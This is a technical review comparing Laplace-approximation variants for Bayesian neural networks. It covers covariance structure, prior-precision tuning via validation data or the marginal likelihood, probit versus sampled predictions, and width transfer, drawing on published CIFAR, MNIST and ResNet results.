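Comparing scores from different papers can be misleading, because the trained network often matters more than the Gaussian placed around it. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.919 for last-layer Laplace at telling CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers. They compare this with 0.819 for dropout and 0.800 for VOGN, both taken from another paper that used a similar network. But their own network scored 0.918 without any Laplace approximation, so the gap came from the network or its training.

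A useful comparison applies several shortcuts to the same trained network, but they can still differ in which weights they treat as uncertain, how they structure the covariance, how they set the prior precision, and which formula they use to turn logits into class probabilities.

### The design study in *Laplace Redux*

In 2021 Daxberger and colleagues varied all four choices and ran most of the combinations on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They set the prior precision either after training (post hoc) or during it (online). The online method regularly pauses training, fits a Laplace approximation to the current weights, and moves the prior precision towards the value with the highest marginal likelihood. Training then continues with the updated precision as its weight decay.

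Among the post-hoc versions, last-layer Laplace typically predicted better than Laplace over all layers, which they attributed to less underfitting. With KFAC, for example, the all-layer version can underfit because its predictive variance is a sum over layers, so at the same prior precision every extra layer can push the class probabilities closer to uniform.

The online method worked reliably only when applied to all the weights. On CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, where good training settings were already known, it matched the post-hoc versions. Without augmentation it could beat them, but it also changes the trained weights, so the improvement may not come from better error bars.

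Approximations with more detailed covariances generally predicted better, and Daxberger and colleagues advise against using a diagonal covariance. The next table gives their results for a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST with the online method. They used three sets of handwritten characters as the unfamiliar inputs.

| Covariance | Test NLL | Accuracy | AUROC | Prediction time |
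|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0.302 | 89.4% | 0.832 | 29.5 s |
| KFAC | 0.282 | 89.9% | 0.836 | 30.6 s |
| Full | 0.285 | 89.8% | 0.876 | 62.8 s |

KFAC matched the full matrix on NLL, with standard errors of about 0.004, and took half the time. On AUROC, KFAC was no better than the diagonal, and the full matrix beat both by about ten times its standard error. So the correlations that KFAC drops or distorts seem to matter for unfamiliar inputs, even when test likelihood doesn't show it.

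The experiment does not isolate the effect of the covariance structure, though. With the online method, that structure influences the prior precision, which influences training, so each row describes different trained networks.

Covariance structure also mattered when a network learned ten tasks in sequence, each using the MNIST digits with their pixels shuffled in a new fixed order. After each task, the Laplace posterior became the prior for the next, which discouraged changes to weights that earlier tasks had determined precisely. All-layer KFAC did best, with about 96 per cent accuracy after ten tasks, ahead of diagonal Laplace and VOGN. Here a poor covariance makes the predictions themselves worse, because it discourages changes to the wrong combinations of weights during later training.

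Whatever the covariance structure, the empirical Fisher tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar data, and the GGN tended to be better on familiar data. When a network fits its training data closely, the empirical Fisher leaves the posterior wide. The resulting wide error bars may explain the difference, since they help detect unfamiliar inputs but lower the likelihood on familiar ones.

### Lower confidence without better detection

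Daxberger and colleagues then chose two last-layer versions to compare with other methods. One, the library's default, uses KFAC and the GGN. The other, which they found most robust to changes in the data, uses a full covariance and the empirical Fisher. Both use the probit approximation. The table gives average confidence (the highest class probability) on unfamiliar inputs, and AUROC. The CIFAR-10 columns average over house numbers, scene photographs (LSUN) and CIFAR-100.

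| Method | MNIST, confidence | MNIST, AUROC | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-10, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 75.0% | 0.965 | 76.1% | 0.921 |
| Last layer, KFAC and GGN | 67.5% | 0.962 | 69.0% | 0.922 |
| Last layer, full and empirical Fisher | 56.1% | 0.964 | 55.7% | 0.924 |
| SWAG | 75.8% | 0.965 | 68.1% | 0.913 |
| Diagonal Gaussian learned in training | 73.2% | 0.958 | 58.8% | 0.887 |
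| Ensemble of five networks | 65.7% | 0.975 | 65.4% | 0.940 |

Both Laplace versions greatly reduced confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but neither detected those inputs noticeably better than the MAP network. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC gains of 0.001 and 0.003 are smaller than the reported spread of 0.005. AUROC depends only on how the inputs rank by confidence, so a method that lowers confidence on every input by a similar amount leaves it unchanged. Detection improves only if the variance grows more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

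Both versions detected unfamiliar inputs better than SWAG on CIFAR-10, but SWAG scored slightly higher than either on MNIST. Daxberger and colleagues' claim that both versions did better than SWAG therefore does not hold on MNIST.

The two Laplace versions differ in both covariance structure and curvature matrix, so we cannot tell from the table which difference lowered confidence further. In calibration tests on the same networks, the default version had the lowest ECE of all the methods on ordinary test images. The empirical Fisher version did best on rotated digits and corrupted photographs, but was slightly worse calibrated than the default on ordinary images.

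The case for last-layer Laplace in this study is largely that it adds little computation. Its training and prediction times were almost the same as the MAP network's. Ensembles, the learned diagonal Gaussian and a sampling method took two to five times as long. SWAG nearly doubled the training time, and its predictions were more than ten times slower because it ran 30 sampled networks. Sampling the logits instead of using the probit approximation slowed last-layer Laplace by only about 20 per cent.

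### All layers or the last layer on trained ResNets

Deng, Zhou and Zhu ran the most direct comparison of all-layer and last-layer versions in their paper on ELLA, which keeps 20 directions in weight space. They applied each method to already trained ResNets with 20 to 56 layers, so every version shared the same MAP weights. David (2025) reports a newer comparison on CIFAR-100 in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, the revised version of *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations*.

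The next table lists their test NLLs alongside two results from Immer and colleagues and from Antorán and colleagues. The rows use different networks, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Network and data | Prior precision | MAP | Diagonal, all layers | KFAC, all layers | KFAC, last layer | 20 or 30 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 (Immer and colleagues) | Validation data | 0.605 | – | 0.601 | – | – |
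| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 (Deng and colleagues) | Tuned; for directions, from weight decay | 0.282 | 0.728 | 0.852 | 0.271 | 0.233 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 (Deng and colleagues) | Tuned; for directions, from weight decay | 0.252 | 0.843 | 1.174 | 0.202 | 0.187 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (Antorán and colleagues) | Held-out images for the last layer | 1.40 | – | 1.12 | 1.06 | – |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (David) | Marginal likelihood; for directions, validation data | 1.040 | – | – | 1.492 | 0.985 |

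These networks are small convolutional classifiers, and their scores from 2020 to 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. But the differences between shortcuts on the same network are still informative.

Deng and colleagues found that diagonal and KFAC posteriors over all layers did far worse than the plain network. They could not explain why, and noted that the *NeuralEF* experiments had a similar result. Judging by the calibration figures, the error bars were much too wide. On ResNet-20, the diagonal version had an accuracy of 92.2 per cent and an ECE of 0.404. A network with that accuracy can be overconfident by at most 7.8 points on average, so most of the error must be underconfidence, and the average confidence must have been between 52 and 67 per cent. For KFAC on ResNet-56, accuracy fell to 89.8 per cent from the MAP network's 94.4, and the same calculation gives an average confidence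 between 32 and 52 per cent.

KFAC's failure also got worse in deeper networks. Its NLL rose from 0.852 at 20 layers to 1.027 at 32, 1.091 at 44 and 1.174 at 56, while the MAP network's NLL was lower at 56 layers than at 20. This is consistent with KFAC adding up variance over layers but omitting the correlations between them that would cancel part of it. The maximum amount by which exact layer blocks can overstate the variance also grows with the number of layers.

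But layer-wise covariance does not always fail. All-layer KFAC roughly matched the MAP network in tests by Immer and colleagues and clearly beat it on CIFAR-100 in tests by Antorán and colleagues, although it was much worse on ImageNet. Any Laplace posterior approaches the MAP network as the prior precision grows, so a wide enough search on validation NLL should have found something close to 0.282 on ResNet-20. The dropped correlations may have made the error bars too wide, but the tuning also failed to correct them.

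The last-layer results disagree too. *Laplace Redux* uses last-layer KFAC by default, with a prior precision from the marginal likelihood, and this was its best calibrated method on CIFAR-10. With the same setup, David measured an NLL of 1.492 on CIFAR-100, much worse than the MAP network's 1.040. When he chose the prior precision by validation NLL instead, he got 10,000, so high that the posterior is effectively the MAP network. Antorán and colleagues had found last-layer KFAC much better than the MAP network on CIFAR-100.

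Within the last layer, the covariance structure had little effect. Deng and colleagues also ran last-layer Laplace without the KFAC approximation, and this changed the NLL by at most 0.011 on any of the four ResNets. By comparison, David's last-layer version was 0.45 worse than the MAP network.

ELLA had a lower NLL than every other Laplace version on all four networks, and its ECE was between 0.007 and 0.009, compared with 0.022 to 0.035 for the last-layer versions. Deng and colleagues tuned the prior precision of the other versions but set ELLA's prior from the training weight decay. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether ELLA did better because it covers all layers, because it keeps few directions, or because its prior suited the networks. A variational method that fine-tunes the trained weights and learns a diagonal Gaussian came very close to ELLA's NLL, with 0.231 on ResNet-20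 and 0.188 on ResNet-56.

On ImageNet, where Deng and colleagues had no other Laplace version to compare with, ELLA's gains were mainly in calibration. It reduced ECE from 0.026 to 0.015 on ResNet-18, from 0.035 to 0.018 on ResNet-34 and from 0.037 to 0.018 on ResNet-50, but lowered NLL by only 0.004 to 0.014. For a vision transformer, ECE fell from 0.039 to 0.022 and NLL from 0.700 to 0.695. The variational method had a lower NLL than ELLA on all three ResNets. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because it can also move the mean of the Gaussian.

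Surveys have not established which shortcut predicts best. Gillis and Trappenberg list linearised and KFAC Laplace over the full network but do not rate them. Ortega and colleagues propose VaLLA partly because diagonal and KFAC approximations may harm performance.

### Calibration and detection on CIFAR-100

David tested more methods than the previous table shows. His main proposal uses a Gaussian over 30 high-curvature directions in the weights of the whole network. It places copies of this Gaussian along a short path of nearby weight settings, samples from them, and runs the original network with each sample, so it is not a linearised method. It uses the same trained checkpoints as the Laplace baselines. The table averages over five checkpoints, and the unfamiliar inputs are house numbers.

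| Method | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 1.040 | 0.096 | 0.849 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.960 | 0.028 | 0.870 |
| Last layer, KFAC, sampled weights | 1.356 | 0.262 | 0.874 |
| Last layer, KFAC, linearised | 1.492 | 0.368 | 0.903 |
| 30 directions chosen with KFAC, linearised | 0.985 | 0.041 | 0.843 |
| David's 30 directions along a path, sampled | 0.951 | 0.013 | 0.867 |
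| Ensemble of five networks | 0.805 | 0.017 | 0.862 |

The linearised last layer had the best detection AUROC in the table, ahead of even the ensemble, but the worst NLL and ECE on ordinary test images. Ranking the methods by detection alone would therefore put it first despite its poor probabilities.

The fifth row uses the method from *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, which builds directions from an all-layer KFAC posterior. David tuned its width on validation data. It improved on the MAP network's NLL and ECE, but temperature scaling, which uses a single number and no covariance matrix, improved them more. Temperature scaling also beat David's own method on NLL for corrupted CIFAR-100 images (2.390 against 2.464) and on both NLL and ECE for ImageNet.

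The choice of directions made little difference in David's tests. In a control experiment with matched priors, he replaced the high-curvature directions with random ones. The high-curvature directions gave a lower ECE on all five checkpoints, but the random ones gave a lower NLL on all five. This suggests that the gain comes more from adding a suitable amount of spread than from finding the right directions.

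### The formula for class probabilities

The two last-layer rows in David's table use the same weights and the same kind of covariance, and sampling and linearising give the same distribution over the logits for the last layer. The gap between 1.356 and 1.492 must therefore come from the formula that averages the class probabilities, from a different prior precision, or from sampling noise.

The probit approximation can by itself make a classifier too cautious. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the training data carry no information about such a shift, and the posterior keeps the prior's full variance along it. For last-layer Laplace with a full covariance, this adds

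$$\frac{\lVert\phi(x_*)\rVert^2}{\lambda C}$$

to the variance of each logit, where $\phi(x_*)$ is the feature vector and $C$ the number of classes. An exact average of the softmax ignores this variance, because it moves all the logits together. The probit formula uses each logit's variance separately and counts it as real uncertainty.

If two logits of 3 and 0 share one random shift with variance 2, their difference is always 3, so the correct probability of the first class is 0.953. The probit formula divides the first logit by 1.34 and gives 0.904.

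With ten classes, a squared feature length of 25 and a prior precision of 1, the extra variance is 2.5 per logit. With 100 classes it is 0.25, so it may explain only part of David's gap. Still, two papers can report different results for the same last-layer posterior when one samples the logits and the other uses the probit formula. Deng and colleagues averaged over 512 samples of the logits. Daxberger and colleagues found that the probit approximation consistently matched or beat sampling for last-layer Laplace, although sampling sometimes did better on unfamiliar inputs. They tuned the prior precision, and a higher value can offset the extra variance.

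### The same prior precision for every shortcut

*Low Rank Based Subspace Inference* removes two of these differences by giving every shortcut the same prior precision and using the probit formula for all the classifiers. The precision came from maximising the marginal likelihood of an all-layer KFAC posterior, for example 32.7 on Fashion-MNIST and 68.1 on CIFAR-10. The remaining differences come only from the weights or directions that each method keeps.

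On four regression datasets, the shortcuts' test NLLs agreed within their standard errors, even though some shortcuts matched the full posterior more closely than others. This is expected on familiar regression data.

The shortcuts did perform differently on the classifiers, including a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on corrupted images. The next table gives the NLL for 200 uncertain weights or directions.

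| Corruption | MAP | Weights of largest magnitude | Weights with largest SWAG variance | Directions from the diagonal | Directions from KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.344 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.313 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.527 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.490 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.354 | 0.352 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.341 |
| Impulse noise | 1.861 | 1.836 | 1.831 | 1.822 | 1.660 |

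Directions from KFAC were best throughout and reduced NLL by 4 to 11 per cent. The other three methods stayed within about 2 per cent of the MAP network. Picking the weights with the largest diagonal Laplace variance gave results so close to the MAP network's that the researchers left that method out. Even the KFAC directions left most of the miscalibration on impulse noise, where ECE fell from 0.233 to 0.203.

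Using the same prior precision for every method isolates the effect of what each one keeps, but it puts the small subsets at a disadvantage. With only 200 of 668,234 weights uncertain, the error bars are very narrow, and users would normally lower the prior precision to compensate, as subnetwork inference does. The table is therefore a better guide to how much variance each shortcut loses than to how well it would predict after tuning.

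Keeping more directions did not always help. On Fashion-MNIST, keeping 120 directions from KFAC cut ECE from the MAP network's 0.041 to 0.010. With 1,000 directions, ECE rose to 0.016 and NLL rose from 0.248 to 0.250. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so adding directions could only widen the error bars, and beyond 120 directions this made calibration slightly worse.

The ELLA paper shows a similar difference between how closely a method matches the full posterior and how well it predicts. On a one-dimensional regression problem with 16 training points, Deng and colleagues found that all-layer KFAC came very close to the full posterior, and that ELLA was closer to it than the diagonal or last-layer approximation. On CIFAR-10, all-layer KFAC predicted worst of these approximations. They also judged ELLA more reliable than KFAC on the regression problem, because the full posterior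 seemed to underestimate the uncertainty between data points. But ELLA confines its uncertainty to a subspace, so with the same settings its error bars cannot be wider than the full posterior's at any input. If they were wider between the data points, the settings must have differed, and the plot did not compare the covariances alone.

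## How tuning the prior precision changes the comparison

In their ResNet-18 tests, Daxberger and colleagues used grid search to choose a prior precision of 40,000 for diagonal Laplace and 500 for their subnetwork method. These values give each uncertain weight a prior standard deviation of 0.005 and 0.045, respectively. They had trained the network with a weight decay of 0.0001, which corresponds to a prior precision of 5 for a loss averaged over 50,000 images. Both methods started from the same weights, but their prior precisions, which set the overall width of the error bars, differed by a factor of 80, and neither matched the prior implied by the training.

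Tuning the prior precision separately for each method is fair in the sense that any user would do it, but a good score may then reflect the tuned precision more than the covariance structure.

### What one number can repair

Suppose a shortcut's version of the GGN has eigenvalues $s_j$ and eigenvectors $u_j$. For an output with gradient $g$, the predictive variance is

$$\sum_j\frac{(u_j^\top g)^2}{s_j+\lambda}.$$

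Every term falls as $\lambda$ rises, so a higher prior precision narrows the error bars at every input, but not evenly. Going from $\lambda=1$ to $\lambda=2$ halves the variance along a direction that the data do not constrain, but lowers it by only 0.5 per cent along a direction with eigenvalue 200. Tuning therefore changes the error bars most on unfamiliar inputs, whose outputs tend to depend on poorly constrained directions, even though the validation data usually contain only familiar inputs.

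In the linear model with two weights and four training examples at $(1,1)$, the diagonal approximation at $\lambda=1$ gave a variance of 0.4 at both the training input and the unfamiliar input $(1,-1)$. The full posterior gave 0.222 and 2 respectively. Raising the diagonal's prior precision to 5 lowers its variance to 0.222 at both inputs. This matches the full posterior exactly at the training input, so validation data from there would reveal no error, but at $(1,-1)$ the underestimate grows from a factor of five to a factor of nine.

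If $\lambda$ is 0.5, treating only $w_1$ as uncertain also gives 0.222 at both inputs. The two shortcuts then have identical error bars at these inputs, even though their prior precisions differ by a factor of ten.

A very high precision hides errors differently, because the prior outweighs the data and the covariance structure then makes little difference. At $\lambda=100$, the diagonal is within 4 per cent of the full posterior at both inputs. But the full posterior gives the unfamiliar input only 8 per cent more variance than the training input, compared with nine times as much at $\lambda=1$.

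Even with its prior precision tuned to 40,000, diagonal Laplace did slightly worse than the MAP network on clean photographs, so the tuning had probably removed most of the method's effect. The paper describes a grid that ends at 10,000, so the search must have gone beyond it. Sampling weights in the original network, as the diagonal version does, may also have raised the tuned value.

### Validation data or the marginal likelihood

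One of the two common ways to choose $\lambda$ is to search over values using validation data. This measures what the user cares about, but it requires held-out data and a new set of predictions for each value.

MacKay's method from 1992, which Alexander Immer and co-workers took up for modern networks in 2021, uses only the training data. It picks the $\lambda$ with the highest marginal likelihood (also called the model evidence). The Laplace approximation replaces the integral over the weights by the volume of a Gaussian, which gives

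$$\log p(\mathcal D\mid\lambda)\approx-\sum_n\ell_n-\frac\lambda2\lVert\hat w\rVert^2+\frac D2\log\lambda-\frac12\log\det P .$$

With the trained weights held fixed, the misfit $\sum_n\ell_n$ does not depend on $\lambda$. The second term favours a small $\lambda$, because large weights are improbable under a narrow prior. The last two terms add up to $-\frac12\sum_j\log(1+s_j/\lambda)$ and favour a large one, because a wide prior spreads its probability over many weight settings that the data then rule out. Setting the derivative to zero gives

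$$\lambda\lVert\hat w\rVert^2=\gamma(\lambda)=\sum_j\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda},$$

where $\gamma$ is the effective number of parameters. MacKay's procedure repeatedly sets $\lambda$ to $\gamma/\lVert\hat w\rVert^2$.

The shortcut affects the selected $\lambda$ through $\det P$, or equivalently through $\gamma$. At a given $\lambda$, the diagonal approximation never lowers $\gamma$ or the average variance over the training inputs. The left side of the equation rises with $\lambda$ and the right side falls, so a larger $\gamma$ moves their crossing point to a higher $\lambda$. For the same trained weights, the diagonal approximation and exact layer blocks therefore never select a lower prior precision than the full matrix. A low-rank update omits some of the eigenvalues, so it selects an equal or lower precision. Its error bars are already at least as wide as the full posterior's at the same $\lambda$,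 and a lower selected precision can widen them further.

In the two-weight model with trained weights of 0.5 each, tuning the prior precision gives $\lambda=1.66$ for the full matrix and $\lambda=2.47$ for the diagonal. Raising $\lambda$ from 1.66 to 2.47 lowers the diagonal's variance from 0.354 to 0.309 at both $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. This brings it closer to the full posterior's variance of 0.207 at $(1,1)$ but further from the full posterior's 1.21 at $(1,-1)$.

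When the full matrix is too large to store, its determinant is also impractical to compute. In their sampling paper, Antorán and colleagues avoid the determinant by estimating $\gamma$ from posterior samples. For a zero-mean sample $\zeta$, the quantity $\zeta^\top\Gamma\zeta$, where $\Gamma$ is the GGN, has expected value $\gamma$ and can be computed using only products with the Jacobian. If the samples are accurate, the selected precision has sampling error but no bias from a simplified covariance.

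### Networks that never reach a minimum

The formula assumes that $\hat w$ minimises the training loss. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz et al., 2022) showed that this assumption fails in two ways for modern networks.

The first problem is that the trained weights $\hat w$ are not a minimum of the training loss, because practitioners use noisy gradients and stop when a validation score is good. They are not a minimum of the linearised network's loss either, since the two losses have the same gradient at $\hat w$, so $\lVert\hat w\rVert^2$ is the wrong term to use in the marginal likelihood. The correction still computes the Jacobian and the GGN at $\hat w$, but replaces $\lVert\hat w\rVert^2$ with $\lVert w_\star\rVert^2$, where $w_\star$ minimises the linearised network's loss. That loss is convex, so it has a single minimum for each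 $\lambda$. The procedure alternates between finding $w_\star$ and updating $\lambda$, and the predictions stay centred on the original network's output.

Training for longer does not remove the need for the correction. The researchers found that the two recipes' predictions differed more as the number of optimisation steps increased.

The second problem is normalisation layers such as batch norm, which rescale a layer's activations. Multiplying the weights that feed such a layer by any positive number $k$ leaves the output unchanged but reduces the weight-decay penalty if $k$ is below 1, so the loss has no minimum. The scale of these weights at the end of training depends on the learning rate, batch size and weight decay.

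The scale of normalised weights is arbitrary, but it affects the error bars. Doubling the weights halves the gradients with respect to them, so with a fixed $\lambda$ they contribute only a quarter as much prior variance to the output, although the network's predictions don't change. Selecting a separate prior precision for each normalised group of weights fixes this, because doubling a group's weights reduces its selected precision to a quarter, which cancels the effect of the smaller gradients.

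The next table shows test NLL with the standard recipe, with $w_\star$ in its place, and with both $w_\star$ and one precision per layer. All versions of a network have the same mean prediction. The first three networks are small enough for the exact GGN, and both ResNet-50 versions use KFAC. The U-Net reconstructs images, and its NLL can be negative because it is computed from probability densities.

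| Network | Standard recipe | With $w_\star$ | With $w_\star$ and layer-wise precisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, MNIST point clouds | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| ResNet, MNIST | 0.252 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| U-Net, tomography | −1.164 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.570 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| ResNet-50 without normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 0.412 | 0.249 | 0.193 |

The gains from $w_\star$ are large. On ResNet-50 with batch norm, the choice of recipe changes NLL by 0.38 with the covariance structure unchanged. That is more than most of the differences between shortcuts on the same network. This may also help explain why last-layer KFAC with a marginal-likelihood prior did so badly in David's CIFAR-100 tests.

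The evidence for layer-wise precisions is weaker. They helped the U-Net a lot. On ResNet-50 they helped the version without normalisation layers but not the version with batch norm, although the theory does not call for them without normalisation. A simplified linear model lowered the best scores further, to 0.109 with batch norm and 0.096 without, even though it drops a constant term that vanishes only in fully normalised networks. So the theory does not account for all of the improvement. The comparisons are between versions of linearised Laplace, so they do not show that the corrected version beats the plain network.

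### The g-prior

Layer-wise precisions mean many numbers to select. The sampling paper of Antorán and colleagues replaces them with one, using a diagonal version of the g-prior, a scaling rule from Bayesian regression. The prior precision of weight $i$ becomes

$$\lambda_i=\alpha\,\Gamma_{ii},$$

where $\Gamma_{ii}$ is the weight's diagonal entry in the GGN and $\alpha$ is the only number to tune. Doubling a normalised weight halves its gradient, which cuts $\Gamma_{ii}$ to a quarter and so raises its prior variance fourfold. The contribution to the output variance, proportional to $J_i^2/\Gamma_{ii}$, stays the same.

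Combined with the diagonal approximation, this prior makes the effect of tuning very simple. The precision of each weight is $(1+\alpha)\Gamma_{ii}$, so the predictive variance for a single output is

$$\frac1{1+\alpha}\sum_i\frac{J_i(x_*)^2}{\Gamma_{ii}}.$$

With a diagonal covariance, changing $\alpha$ multiplies every error bar by the same factor, so it doesn't change which inputs have the widest ones. With a full covariance, $\alpha$ still changes the ranking. A weight whose gradient is zero on all the training data gets a prior precision of zero, and so an infinite prior variance. An implementation has to exclude such weights or set a minimum value for $\Gamma_{ii}$.

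### Reusing a precision across network widths

The best $\lambda$ usually differs between small and large networks, so searching on a small network usually won't find the best value for a large one. For a last layer with $d$ features and equal prior variance for each weight, the prior variance of the output is the sum of the squares of the $d$ features, divided by $\lambda$. With 32 times as many features of the same typical size, that sum is 32 times larger.

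Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026), in *σ Transfer*, rescale the prior to remove this dependence. In the last-layer example, they divide each weight's prior variance by $d$, which turns the sum into an average. Their rule sets each layer's scale according to its width. It also relies on the Maximal Update Parametrization (μP), a way of setting initial weights and learning rates so that networks of different widths train alike.

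They prove that, for fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth, the prior covariance of the outputs approaches a limit as width grows. With the full GGN, the posterior covariance therefore also approaches a limit. If the validation NLL curves of the small and large networks never differ by more than $\epsilon$, using the precision tuned on the small network raises the large network's validation NLL by at most $2\epsilon$ compared with tuning it directly.

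On MNIST, searching 61 values of $\lambda$ for a full last-layer posterior took 1.5 seconds on a network of width 128 and 7,560 seconds at width 4,096. The search was about 5,000 times faster on the small network, but the large network still has to fit one posterior, so the total speedup is at most about 61 times. With μP and a rescaled prior, using the small network's value on the large one raised NLL by 0.002. Reusing the precision changed NLL by about 0.1 with an ordinary training set-up and prior, and by about 0.16 with μP and an ordinary prior, so the rescaled prior is essential for reusing the precision under μP.

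Bergna and colleagues also selected the precision on a public language model with one billion weights and reused it on one with seven billion, for last-layer classifiers on ten tasks. On seven tasks, the search selected the same value for both models, and reusing the precision raised NLL by less than 0.0001 on average. Searching on the smaller model was only about 2.3 times faster at the median, although the largest speedup was 330 times. Reusing the ordinary prior's precision raised NLL by only 0.0036 on average, so the advantage over that prior is small here. When they corrected the marginal likelihood to account for the best weights changing with $\lambda$, the precisions selected on the two models differed by the same average factor for both priors, about 1.5.

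The guarantee for the full GGN does not hold for the diagonal or KFAC. Suppose the only training example has gradient $(1,0)$ and a test input has gradient $(0,1)$. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. The rotation leaves their inner products unchanged, so the full posterior's variance at the test input stays at $1/\lambda$. With noise variance 1, the diagonal posterior's variance there falls from $1/\lambda$ to $1/(\lambda+\tfrac12)$. Two widths could therefore have the same prior covariance of the outputs but different diagonal posteriors.

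For these shortcuts, the proof also requires the eigenvalues of the simplified curvature, weighted by how strongly the gradients point along each eigenvector, to converge. Nobody has tested this directly. KFAC must also add the prior exactly, which rules out the factored prior of Ritter and colleagues. In practice, last-layer diagonal and KFAC posteriors transferred about as well as the full one, with NLL changes of at most 0.006 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

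The guarantee also does not cover marginal likelihood over all the weights, because the scaled squared norm of the hidden weights keeps growing with width, so the selected precision need not converge. With a full covariance over all weights, increasing the width from 32 to 128 improved NLL by 0.007 on one dataset but worsened it by 0.078 on another.

### More data

The best prior precision can also depend on the amount of training data. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on growing subsets of standard datasets. Uncertainty estimates from dropout, ensembles and sampling methods followed power laws in the number of examples $N$, with exponents that varied with the method and training set-up. For linearised Laplace, their analysis gives a posterior variance that approaches a $1/N$ trend.

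This happens because, along a direction in weight space where each example adds curvature $c$, the variance is $1/(cN+\lambda)$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ only once $cN$ is much larger than $\lambda$. With $c=0.1$ and 50,000 examples, $cN$ is 5,000, so doubling the data roughly halves the variance at $\lambda=5$ but lowers it by only 10 per cent at $\lambda=40{,}000$. Along a direction with $c=0$, more data never reduces the variance.

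Rosso and colleagues also fitted a Laplace approximation to the LoRA adapters of Phi-2, a small language model, and found that the uncertainty stayed flat regardless of the amount of fine-tuning data. They attribute this to the huge amount of pretraining data, which leaves little for a small fine-tuning set to change. A prior precision that outweighs the curvature from the fine-tuning data would also keep the uncertainty flat, so this result alone does not distinguish between the two explanations.

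### Is the full posterior the right target?

The best argument for matching the full posterior concerns inputs without validation data. In regression, the full posterior is the exact posterior of the linearised network, so an approximation can be checked against it at any input without labels. Tuning $\lambda$ on familiar data cannot replace that check. In the two-weight model, tuning made the diagonal approximation look perfect at the training input but increased its largest error. People who use error bars to decide which examples to label, or when a model should decline to answer, need them to be wider on unfamiliar inputs.

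The best argument against judging an approximation by how closely it matches the full posterior is that the full posterior depends on its prior, which is often arbitrary. With normalisation layers and a single $\lambda$, the learning rate and batch size affect the full posterior's error bars through the scale of the weights, and a perfect match would reproduce that dependence. Bergna and colleagues measured how much the prior can matter by fitting diagonal posteriors over all the weights of the same width-4,096 MNIST networks. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.745 with equal prior variances and the best single $\lambda$, and 0.950 with their rescaled prior. Both posteriors had the same covariance structure, and tuning $\lambda$ with equal prior variances could not have closed the gap.

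For most networks in use, the second argument is the stronger one, but it is an objection to the prior, not to fidelity. Matching the full posterior becomes a sensible aim once the prior no longer depends on an arbitrary scale. Most existing fidelity tests do not meet that condition. Raha and colleagues, for example, used a prior precision of 1 for every weight of their residual networks, which normally contain normalisation layers. Rescaling one layer's weights in such a network would leave every prediction unchanged, but it would change both the full posterior they compared against and which weights have the largest gradients.
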